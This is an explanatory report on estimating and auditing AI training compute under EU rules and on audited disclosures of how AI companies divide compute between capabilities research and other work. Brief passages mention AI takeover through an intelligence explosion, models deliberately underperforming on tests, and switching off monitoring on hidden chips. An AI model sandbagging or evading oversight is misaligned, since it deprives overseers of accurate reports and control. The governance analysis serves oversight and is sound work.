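Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which a small router chooses a few of many separate blocks, called experts, to process each token. In DeepSeek-V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters for V3, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The formula requires the active number because the other parameters are not used to process that token.

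*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, lists the training text as 14.8 trillion tokens. A count based on 37 billion parameters comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. Using 671 billion parameters instead raises the count 18-fold to 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

The error can be even larger for newer models. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates that Trinity Large took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, based on its 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. Using all 400 billion of its parameters would inflate the estimate about 31 times, to 4.1 × 10²⁵. The paper also estimates that Qwen3-8B, a dense model with a fiftieth of Trinity's total parameters, took slightly more compute, 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Estimating training compute therefore requires the active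 parameter count and the number of tokens, not just the total parameter count.

### Numbers with fewer bits

Storing numbers in fewer bits makes a chip's arithmetic less exact, but each halving of the bits typically doubles the chip's peak speed. Under the European guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this, arguing that for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

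Precision affects the hardware calculation. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China. It reports using 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.66 million for all 14.8 trillion. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that time gives about 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 35% of the 16-bit peak but only 17% of the 8-bit peak. A developer that multiplied the 17% by the 16-bit peak would underestimate the total by half, even though both figures are correct. To prevent this, developers have to report the number format along with the peak speed and utilisation. For chips that handle several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

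The study makes an odd exception for designs that use one-bit parameters. It suggests that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16, because such designs use an estimated 38 times less energy for the arithmetic. But using less energy isn't the same as performing fewer operations, and the study elsewhere recommends counting the operations actually performed. The lower factor would cut the reported count for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to about 2.7 × 10²⁴. The Commission's rule of counting every operation equally prevents this.

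### Which computation belongs to a model

Neither formula determines which stages of training to count. The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, it is only the computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, developers must use the cumulative amount, which generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, meaning training material produced by another model or an earlier version of the same model.

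The guidelines exclude computation whose only benefit is what people learn from it, such as exploratory research and discarded experiments. They also exclude computation used to run safety tests and other evaluations, generate publicly available synthetic data, and train helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

Erben and colleagues call their definition "inclusionary by-default". It counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Despite the name, it leaves out some computation that the Commission counts, such as generating synthetic data that could train other models, even if the developer keeps that data private. They acknowledge that this exclusion is in tension with the AI Act, whose recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the total.

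Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose a much broader count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. It includes all the compute a developer uses on a project, including failed branches and the training of any larger model from which the final one learned. The invented project below shows how much the choice of what to count affects the total. All figures are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

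| Activity | Compute | Updates only | Joint Research Centre study | EU cumulative count | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2.0 | – | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning updates and fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
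| Failed runs and abandoned versions | 2.0 | – | – | – | 2.0 |
| Training a larger in-house model to learn from | 20.0 | – | – | – | 20.0 |
| **Total** | **33.0** | **7.5** | **9.0** | **11.0** | **33.0** |

The EU threshold is 10 on this scale. The project falls below it under two of the definitions and above it under the other two, although every figure in the table is accurate. The table includes reinforcement learning attempts in the EU count because they clearly contribute to a model's capabilities, though the guidelines don't mention them by name.

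### Seven accounting principles

Casper, Bailey and Schreier wrote their principles to make this kind of result harder to engineer. They were partly responding to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose guidance excludes discarded branches and repeated calculations. Their seven principles are:

1. Count all the technical costs and compute that the developer spends on a project, even on work that isn't strictly necessary or doesn't feed directly into the final model.
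2. Exclude open resources that the developer obtained free from others. Purchased data and paid queries to another company's model still count.
3. Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, if the developer can show that it doesn't also make the model more capable.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exclusion.
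6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one triggers the rule.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

The sixth principle deals with substitution. Model-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computation, so a developer near a compute threshold could stay under it by buying more human-written data, which is expensive but takes almost no computation. A cost threshold would still cover that developer.

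The third principle is the most doubtful. Erben and colleagues warn against exempting safety training because it is hard to separate from training for ability. The exemption also doesn't seem worth the trouble, since it would hardly change the total. They estimate that Llama's fine-tuning on example answers, only part of which was for safety, took about 1% of its pre-training compute. Excluding safety tests, as the Commission does, is easier to justify because a test doesn't change the model.

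### How an accurate count can end up too low

A rule that ignores discarded work can miss most of the computation used to generate synthetic data. A developer might generate 100 answers to a question and train on the best ten. Counting only those ten would leave out 90% of the computation. The European Commission's guidelines count all 100, but they exempt publicly accessible synthetic data without specifying who must have published it. If the developer in the table published its own synthetic data, its total would fall from 11 to 9. The warning sign would be a large dataset that the developer released shortly before training on it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier suggest counting anything the developer itself released in, for example, the six months before the project began.

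Erben and colleagues reasonably object to counting synthetic data at all. If one company generated its training data and another bought the same data, only the first would know how much compute it took to generate. The fourth principle partly answers this objection, since the buyer could estimate the compute from the price. That estimate might be poor, but excluding the data would reward developers for moving work out of the training run.

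In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The guidelines exclude the teacher's training, so a student could gain much of the ability of a 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model while its own count stayed below 10²⁵. One sign of distillation is a model that performs unusually well for its compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier cite DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million didn't include training R1, a model that helped to teach it. Under their first principle, the student's total would include all of the teacher's training. But a company with one teacher and ten students would then count the same training ten times. An itemised report could list the teacher separately and identify which models learned from it, giving the regulator the information without inflating every total.

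Failed runs raise a similar problem. A developer might train five complete versions of a model and release the best. The guidelines would count only the released version if nothing from the others went into it, as would Erben and colleagues, while Casper, Bailey and Schreier would count all five. Choosing among the five probably did improve the product. But research also helps many later models, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier admit that no rule will divide its compute cleanly among those models. The usual sign of discarded runs would be unexplained chip-hours around the time of the run. When a run crashes and resumes from a saved copy, the work up to that copy should count because it is part of the final model.

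Developers can also combine several trained models into one. If ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each become the experts in a single larger model, the total could be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, depending on whether one model or all ten are counted. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component because they argue that combining models adds little new ability, but they concede that a developer could hide compute this way. For models that merge into a single set of parameters, they would count any shared starting model once and add the separate training of each version. The Commission's guidelines include the training behind any weights that the developer merges or uses as a starting point, which closes the loophole for both kinds of combination. Separate training histories for different parts of a model are a sign that it was made by combining models.

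In the EU, fine-tuning by the original developer always counts towards the same model, even after release, so a developer can't reset its compute count by releasing an unfinished model. The one-third rule applies only when an unrelated company modifies the model. If that company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. For Llama, the systemic-risk figure is about a quarter of the limit that applies when the compute is known.

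The one-third rule lets a model cross the threshold in steps. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second added less than a third of the original compute. If the companies planned this together, the guidelines would count work done on the first company's behalf, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier would treat formal partners as one developer. If they acted independently, only a rule based on the combined total would cover the model.

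The margins of error also leave developers some room to report a total below the threshold. A developer that expects to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could make slightly favourable assumptions about utilisation and report 9.5 × 10²⁴, which is well within the 30% margin. The guidelines require developers to use their best judgement and record their assumptions, so an auditor could notice if every assumption lowered the total. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall below the threshold if its developer left out 18% on this basis. A regulator could prevent both problems by requiring a full count from any developer whose estimate is within 30% of the threshold.

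### What reinforcement learning does to the count

The short formula works well for pre-training because the model learns from every token it processes. In reinforcement learning, the model may generate many attempts and learn from only some of them. Generating a token takes a forward pass, at two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes the usual six. A better approximation for this stage is therefore:

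C ≈ 2 × P × tokens generated + 6 × P × tokens used for updates

Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters generates one trillion tokens and is trained on a quarter of them. Generation takes 7.4 × 10²² FLOP and the updates take 5.6 × 10²² FLOP. A developer that applied the short formula only to the tokens used for updates would leave out more than half of the total.

Chips may also perform fewer operations per second when generating text than when training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that DeepSeek's H800 chips produce an average of 1,850 tokens per second each when serving its models. At two operations per token for each of 37 billion parameters, that is about 137 trillion FLOP/s, or 40% of the speed calculated above for training V3. Generation during reinforcement learning may be faster or slower than generation for customers, but if the ratio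 is similar, applying the training utilisation to the hours spent generating attempts would overstate their compute by a factor of about 2.5. A share of chip-hours can therefore differ from a share of FLOP, so the 17% of GPU-hours that reinforcement learning took in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* could be a noticeably smaller share of the operations.

AlphaGo Zero, an older system that learned Go by playing against itself, shows how far this shift could go. It searched through possible continuations before each move and then trained on the result. Erben and colleagues put the search at 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and the training at 10¹¹, so counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Language models are far from that ratio, but the share of their compute that goes to later training is growing. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1,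 compared with their own estimate of 1% for Llama's fine-tuning, and say they probably wouldn't have predicted this a year earlier.

Some later training also has effects out of proportion to its compute. One technique for teaching a 405-billion-parameter model to prefer better answers took an estimated 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training, but raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. A stage that small won't be noticeable in the total under any accounting rule, so a regulator that cares about it has to ask for it specifically.

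The boundary is least clear when a model learns from its own use. If a developer trains a model on its conversations with customers, the chips that produced the replies were serving customers and generating training data at the same time. The replies depend on the model's current state, so the computation that produced them belongs to the model under the Joint Research Centre study's test. If the Commission's rule on discarded samples also applied, the developer would have to include the conversations it considered and rejected, which could add much of the computation used to serve customers to the training total. The guidelines don't mention this case.

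## Reporting how a company divides its compute

One model's compute is hard to define when the same chips serve customers, generate training data and run experiments. A compute allocation disclosure gives the share of a company's chip-hours that went to each kind of work. It avoids part of this problem because it starts with the company instead of the model. In November 2026, three researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed that AI companies publish these disclosures regularly and let outside auditors verify them. Lifland (2026) made the general case in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and Dean and Larsen published a procedure a week later.

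### Why proposals to slow AI research turn to compute

Interest in these reports grew in 2026 with calls to slow AI research. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. Pacing means delaying when AI systems reach a given level of ability, and the main worry behind it is recursive self-improvement. In August, AI Futures Project responded to the letter with a set of proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*.

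A company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* argues that no company wants to go first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A company would have more reason to slow down if it could see that its rivals were slowing down too. For example, when OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026, an audited allocation report would have shown its competitors how it was using the chips during the pause.

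Moving chips from research to customers also costs a company less than switching them off. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 while spending $2.4 billion on serving customers, and Anthropic says in its filing that demand exceeds its available compute. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also favours moving compute and talent to inference, new applications or safer research, but only once automated research crosses a threshold of severe risk. In the independent proposal *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers layered limits on research compute to a pause, arguing that pauses don't gain the most time at the levels of AI ability where time matters most.

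The AI Futures Project's August version set minimums. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The November version directly limits the compute used for research that makes models more capable. Under either rule, someone has to establish how the company divides its compute.

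### From a log to a published share

Dean and Larsen start with a database in which the company logs every workload. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the company also records the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started. For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later goes into training. It also keeps a transcript, unless it has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

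An auditor can compare linked entries. In the proposal's sample log, a customer workload and the classifier that checks it for misuse each process 41 million tokens. The counts should match if the classifier reads the whole workload. If a classifier meant to monitor a large workload had read only a few tokens, the mismatch would need an explanation.

Next, the company converts hours on different chips to one unit, such as H100 equivalents. The conversion can considerably change each use's share of the total. Suppose research takes 100,000 hours on a new chip and serving customers takes 200,000 hours on H100s. Without conversion, research accounts for a third of the total. If each new chip counts as two H100s, the share is 50%, and if it counts as three, the share is 60%. The right ratio isn't obvious, because a chip's advantage depends on the number format and may differ between training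 and inference. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their ratios. If a company suddenly changed a ratio as it neared a limit, that would be a reason to look more closely.

The company then uses AI and human reviewers to sort the workloads by whether they advance capabilities. Finally, it estimates idle compute, which includes spare chips kept to replace failed ones, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Idle time has no job to log, so the estimate amounts to the company's chip-hours minus the hours in the database. An unlogged job would look like idle time unless something else, such as the site's power use, showed that the chips were busy.

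The published report might appear every two weeks. It would give the shares, explain how the company and its auditor arrived at them, list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be chosen.

### What the example figures show

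Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an invented company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that later goes into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research and development without significant capabilities effects | 4% | 11% |
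| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Their headline comparison is 66% with 20%. The 66% is the 64% for capabilities research plus the 2% for customer traffic that feeds into training. They don't give the 1% in the second column, but the total and the headline figure both require it. Their caption describes the 2% as part of the 19% for customers, although the column adds up to 100% only if the two are separate. In a real report, a company would have to specify whether the 19% includes the 2%, because that would determine whether a company at the limit had complied.

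The "before" column is fairly realistic. According to Tom's Hardware, 66% or more of Anthropic's first-half compute spending went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% went to serving paying customers. Free access to Claude accounted for up to 7%, which Dean and Larsen's definitions would add to the customer share. But the two 66% figures match partly by coincidence, because Anthropic's measures money, includes safety research and doesn't list idle chips separately. The company also doesn't disclose how it decides what counts as training, research or serving.

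A limit on the share of compute doesn't fix the amount. If a cap cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, that research will be back to its original amount of compute once the company's total grows 3.3-fold. Anthropic's compute bill grew 3.8-fold in a year, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If its hardware grew at that rate, the recovery would take about 11 months, though the research would still have much less compute than it would have had without the cap. Dean and Larsen accordingly claim only that a cap would buy time. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They add that this is most likely too little to prevent AI systems from taking over.

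### What counts as capabilities research

Safety research is the hardest to classify because much of it also makes models more useful. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can both reduce dangerous mistakes and improve the product. Dean and Larsen count work with "any positive capabilities effects" as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. But they define the other category as research with "minimal" effects on capabilities, so a project with a small positive effect could belong in either. They concede that a crisp definition is difficult, and say the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't gain much capability from work that isn't counted as capabilities research.

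Under a cap, the strict definition would make safety work that also improves the model compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 20%, and a company might drop the safety work first. A looser definition would protect that work but would give every team a reason to call its project safety research.

In August the AI Futures Project proposed avoiding the problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that used this allowance for capabilities research would pay for the compute and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might then avoid testing their ideas on the company's best models and code, which they couldn't publish, and the safety work would become less relevant. The group suggested starting with a minimum of about 5% of compute and letting auditors approve exceptions. In its modelling, it assumed that spending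 25% of compute on published safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly. At that assumed ratio, the 11% in the table would add about two percentage points to the 20% cap, though Dean and Larsen's narrower category should advance capabilities less.

A company may answer a customer in January, report the compute as customer service two weeks later and decide in June to train on the conversation. That report would then be wrong, although nobody lied when writing it. The log has a field for whether customer traffic goes into training, but someone would have to update it and correct earlier reports. Dean and Larsen count traffic even if the company paraphrases it before training, and paraphrased traffic is harder to trace. Training data whose origin isn't clear from the log would be a sign of missed traffic. The August proposal was simpler and stricter,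 since it would have barred companies from training on customer data at all.

Auditing is also weaker for customers who don't let the company retain their data, because the auditor has no transcripts to read. Token counts show how much the model wrote, but not whether it was helping a bank or doing the company's own research. A very large account of this kind with no identifiable outside customer would deserve attention.

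A company can also have research done on someone else's chips. An outside firm might generate training data, or run a model's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks, and send back the best results. Lifland adds that a company could use a competitor's publicly available model for its own research. In both cases the other firm would report the work as customer service, and the company that benefits would have no chip-hours to report for it. Adding up every company's disclosures wouldn't reveal the research, since all the figures could be correct. The August proposal would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data. Dean and Larsen would at least have each company declare in its report that it isn't doing research this way. Signs of such research would include invoices for data or model access, and training datasets that no logged job produced or collected.

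### Weaknesses and extra auditing

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit would put companies under strong pressure to get round it. They list seven kinds of attack. Their diagram places five where the company turns its workloads into log entries, and two where it turns the log into published shares. The last two, using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities research, worry them most because a company can drift into them without intending to deceive. For example, a team that has used up its capped compute has an incentive to see a borderline project as safety research. Executives could also lie, or a group of staff could hide work from the leadership.

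The random sample of projects helps against some of this. If a company has mislabelled a tenth of the compute it reports as research without capabilities effects, a sample of 30 will include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If it has mislabelled 2%, the chance is about 45%. But readers would judge each project by a description, probably written by the company, and might not recognise a capabilities project that has a convincing safety purpose. The sample also doesn't cover customer service, which uses half of the compute in the "after" example.

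Better auditing would therefore need access to the underlying records. The AI Futures Project proposed in August that auditors have the access of a privileged employee and check that work reported as serving customers was actually for that purpose. It also proposed interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers, and suggested that whistleblowers alone might be enough if penalties were harsh. Dean and Larsen also expect that a legal duty would make chief executives and boards check their own figures more carefully. They would put the disclosures in the safety framework that California requires until the disclosures can go into financial filings.

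### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional auditing measures, a company's disclosure could have an error of only about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. In their summary of the argument, they don't say what the 6% is a share of, and they present the number as the result of reasoning, not of a trial in which someone tried to deceive an auditor. They say that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail. Nobody has yet tested such a system in public, so the number is best treated as a target.

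The missing denominator makes a large difference. Suppose a company reports that its capabilities research is exactly at a cap of 20%, and the whole error consists of hidden capabilities research.

| What the 6% is a share of | Actual capabilities share | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| All the company's compute | 26% | 30% |
| Compute reported as something other than capabilities research | 24.8% | 24% |
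| Compute reported as capabilities research | 21.2% | 6% |

For a company with 100,000 H100s, the first reading would allow 6,000 extra chips. Over 90 days, at the 400 trillion FLOP/s that Meta achieved per chip, these could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the European threshold for a model with systemic risk. The third reading would allow 1,200 chips and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over a third of that threshold.

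If the first reading is right, the error matters more as the cap gets tighter. An error of six percentage points would put a company 40% over a 15% cap, and would more than double the 5% that the August proposal left for capabilities research. A regulator who wanted to be sure the actual share stayed below 20% would have to set the reported limit at 14%.

Even so, this would be accurate enough for some purposes. A company that fell from 66% to a true share of 26% would have cut its capabilities research by about 60%, which is a real slowdown. The error would matter more if two rivals had both promised 20% and each suspected the other of using 26%.

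### Whether the shares reveal enough

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that verifiers can check the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future. But in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects that neither a model's total training FLOP nor the split between training and inference would suffice against a state that develops or uses AI in secret. For example, an agreement might permit only approved models or ban the use of AI for covert influence campaigns. A country could report its split accurately and still break either rule with the compute it reports as inference.

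This objection is stronger for the largest companies. The developer in the earlier example trained its model on 10,000 chips for 60 days. Those chips would be 1% of the compute of a company with a million H100 equivalents, a total that Epoch AI's estimates suggest OpenAI has passed. Rounding to whole percentages could therefore hide an entire training run above the European threshold.

Lifland offers an indirect reply to Cankaya. Almost any limit on AI development can fail if a company does the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching, so verifying the limit requires an account of all the chips. One of the August proposals, for example, would bar a company from using a new model in its own research until nine months after training it. To check compliance, an auditor would have to find out which model each internal job runs, distinguish the company's own use from its customers', and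 make sure that no chips are missing from the account. The rule doesn't mention a compute share, but checking it takes much of the same information as checking a share would. A company could also evade rules that require safeguards, such as monitoring, by switching the safeguards off on hidden chips.

Lifland also argues that delaying only training runs would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep finding better methods through smaller experiments, and the company could apply them all at once when it was allowed to train again. Others might steal the unused methods in the meantime. A limit on all capabilities research would also cover those experiments, but checking compliance would require a breakdown of everything the company runs.

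Both arguments can be right. Nearly every rule requires a complete inventory of chips and a trustworthy log of their work. Only some rules, including the caps Lifland favours, also require knowing how compute is divided between capabilities and other research, and Lifland accepts that publishing the shares is less essential than verifying them. Cankaya's objection applies mainly to a verifier who sees only the shares, whereas the auditor in Dean and Larsen's scheme can examine individual workloads.

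The more important difference is who makes the record. Dean and Larsen rely on the company's own logging system. Cankaya assumes that the company and its government may be colluding to deceive, and wants independent evidence of each workload from devices on the data centre's network. Auditing the company's log seems a reasonable place to start with a domestic company that faces legal penalties and has employees who might report false entries, but between rival states it would add little to the company's word.

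### Responses up to December 2026

By early December no AI company appeared to have adopted the full procedure or announced a trial of it. The closest steps were Anthropic's voluntary measurements in September, which include compute allocation, and its stock-market filing. The filing puts some of the spending figures in a document that carries legal liability, as Dean and Larsen recommend, but its accounting categories don't separate safety research from capabilities research.

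People in AI policy disagree about whether to compel disclosure. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to publish much more about how far they have automated their research. Compute shares would fit within such reporting. They consider the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable, but they oppose making this kind of disclosure a legal duty and would reserve mandates for matters such as risk management and incidents. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

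People also disagree about what the US government can do under existing law. According to the August proposal, the government could require companies to pace their development with almost no preparation on its part. A commenter on the AI Futures Project site replied that agencies have only the powers Congress has given them, that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, and that a new statute would take too long. This objection is stronger against a compulsory cap than against disclosure, which companies could begin voluntarily.

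Critics of pacing often worry that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It predicts that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses proportionally less ground. This also makes a cap less effective at slowing AI, since cutting research compute by 70% would slow progress by less than 70%.

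## Checking a report against cloud, energy and financial records

An auditor who works from a developer's own log has to trust that the developer kept it honestly. But cloud companies, electricity utilities, chip sellers and accountants also keep records of the same activity for their own reasons. A regulator can compare these records with the developer's reported figure without installing new equipment. The checks range from rereading the developer's paperwork to obtaining a supplier's data about the developer.

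### Comparing the developer's own estimates

The least intrusive check uses only what the developer has already sent. A regulator that receives both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate can compare the two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible, and so as evidence that the developer hasn't complied, but they note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. For gaps in between, the regulator can ask the developer to justify each estimate and disclose its inputs. Article 91 of the AI Act empowers the Commission to request this information.

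The tenfold limit catches only gross errors. If a developer correctly gave 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP as its hardware estimate and falsely gave 9 × 10²⁴ as its parameter estimate, the two would differ by less than a factor of five, which is within the limit. A developer could also falsify both estimates so that they agree. Erben and colleagues accept that the comparison can't detect this kind of fraud, because the same company supplies both figures.

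More detailed records are harder to fake, but they take more work to manage. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for each chip. Averages reduce paperwork, but they also remove the small irregularities that a forger would struggle to imitate.

The regulator therefore needs at least one figure from somewhere else.

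| Record | Who holds it | What it measures | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | Anyone who can use the model | The model's ability | A rough estimate of training compute |
| Audited accounts | The developer and its auditor | Spending on compute | A rough upper bound for the whole company |
| Chip purchases | Sellers, shippers and customs authorities | Chips the developer owns | An upper bound on computing with those chips |
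| Electricity readings | The utility or site operator | Energy used by the whole site | An estimate of chip activity, and a rough upper bound for one run |
| Cloud billing | The cloud company | Chips assigned to a customer, and for how long | An upper bound on a run at that cloud company |
| Cluster and chip measurements | The cloud company | Processor load, network traffic and power | A tighter upper bound, and evidence of the type of workload |

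An upper bound on a developer's compute is better evidence that it stayed below a threshold than that it crossed one. A company that had access to only enough chips for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP can't have used them to train a model above the EU threshold. A company with enough for 5 × 10²⁵ could have, but it could also have spent most of that compute on something else.

### Working backwards from a model's ability

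A regulator can estimate a released model's compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, without asking anyone for records. As developers increase a model's size, training data and compute, its errors on text it hasn't seen fall in a fairly regular way, and those errors help predict its benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues propose working backward from the scores to the compute to spot-check models that developers have reported as clearly below the threshold.

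The scores can't reliably distinguish 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from twice that amount, because a new generation of models generally needs about ten times the compute of the last one for a meaningful improvement (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024).

Test scores also depend on much besides compute. Distillation, or the kind of progress that METR found at Anthropic, would make a compute estimate based on scores too high, and deliberate underperformance on the tests would make it too low. A surprisingly high score is a good reason to ask how the developer achieved it, but it isn't evidence of a false report.

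### Accounts, chip purchases and electricity

Audited accounts are useful because the developer prepares them for investors and tax authorities, who have their own reasons to object to false figures. They can rule out a large run at a small company that spent very little on compute, unless an investor supplied the chips free. They are much less useful for large companies. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, at $7 million. At that price, Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 would pay for more than 1,200 runs at the threshold, so nobody could find one undeclared run in the total.

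*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes checking whether a customer's stated use of chips is plausible by comparing it with the customer's business registration, annual reports and financial statements. For example, unusually heavy compute use by a biology laboratory would be a reason to inquire further. The paper rates this check as low in effectiveness because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would explain the purchase.

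Chip purchases limit how much computing a developer can do on its own hardware. Some companies announce their purchases, as Meta did when it said it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Erben and colleagues suggest also requiring sellers to disclose large transactions. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass through server builders, a few major distributors and many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends following a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and the receiving site's intake records. According to the paper, this would probably work only against people of low to moderate sophistication, because more sophisticated ones could forge the documents.

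In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the alleged scheme used non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who compared the stickers with the paperwork would have found a match. Testing whether the machines worked would have exposed the replicas, and checking the electricity bill might have too, because dummy servers use no power.

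The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance, including consumption and data traffic. A site with several hundred H100s would reach that limit, so the rule should cover any European site that could train a model above the threshold in a reasonable time. But an annual total for the site is little help in checking a run that lasted a month, which requires readings that cover the dates of the run.

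Energy use isn't a direct measure of operations. Chips use some power when idle and more when they move data, and Heim and colleagues note that power doesn't rise in proportion to performance. A regulator can convert energy into chip-hours fairly well if it knows the type of chip and the site's cooling needs, but it must still assume a utilisation rate to convert chip-hours into FLOP.

### What cloud companies can confirm

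Cloud companies hold the most informative records, but these are also the most intrusive to use. Heim and colleagues divide the technical data into four levels. The first is billing data, which shows what type of chips a customer rented and for how many hours. Customers can hardly alter it. The second is cluster data, which includes power use and traffic between servers. The third is chip-level data, which some cloud companies collect and which includes how busy the processors and their memory are. Customers can distort the second and third levels by changing how their workloads run, though this probably slows the work. The fourth is the customer's code and data, which cloud companies generally don't inspect.

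A cloud company that has only billing data can apply the hardware method by assuming a utilisation rate. Heim and colleagues call the result a theoretical compute budget. Measurements from the chips give an empirical budget, which is more accurate because it uses observed activity instead of an assumed rate. Both budgets are only upper bounds on the size of a run.

The next step is workload classification, which means working out what kind of job the chips were doing. Billing data gives a first indication, since a customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for two months is probably training a large model. Cluster data can support this conclusion. Heim and colleagues expect chips in large-scale training to stay at a fairly constant load and exchange data in regular patterns while sending little to the internet. A service that answers customers' questions would have more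 outside traffic, and its load would probably rise and fall with demand.

A program can learn to recognise these patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers trained on measurements from a collection of more than 3,000 workloads told AI workloads apart, across ten model designs, with 95% accuracy. The test was easier than classifying workloads in a commercial cloud, because researchers ran most of the sample workloads themselves, the software and equipment were more uniform, and nobody was trying to fool the classifiers.

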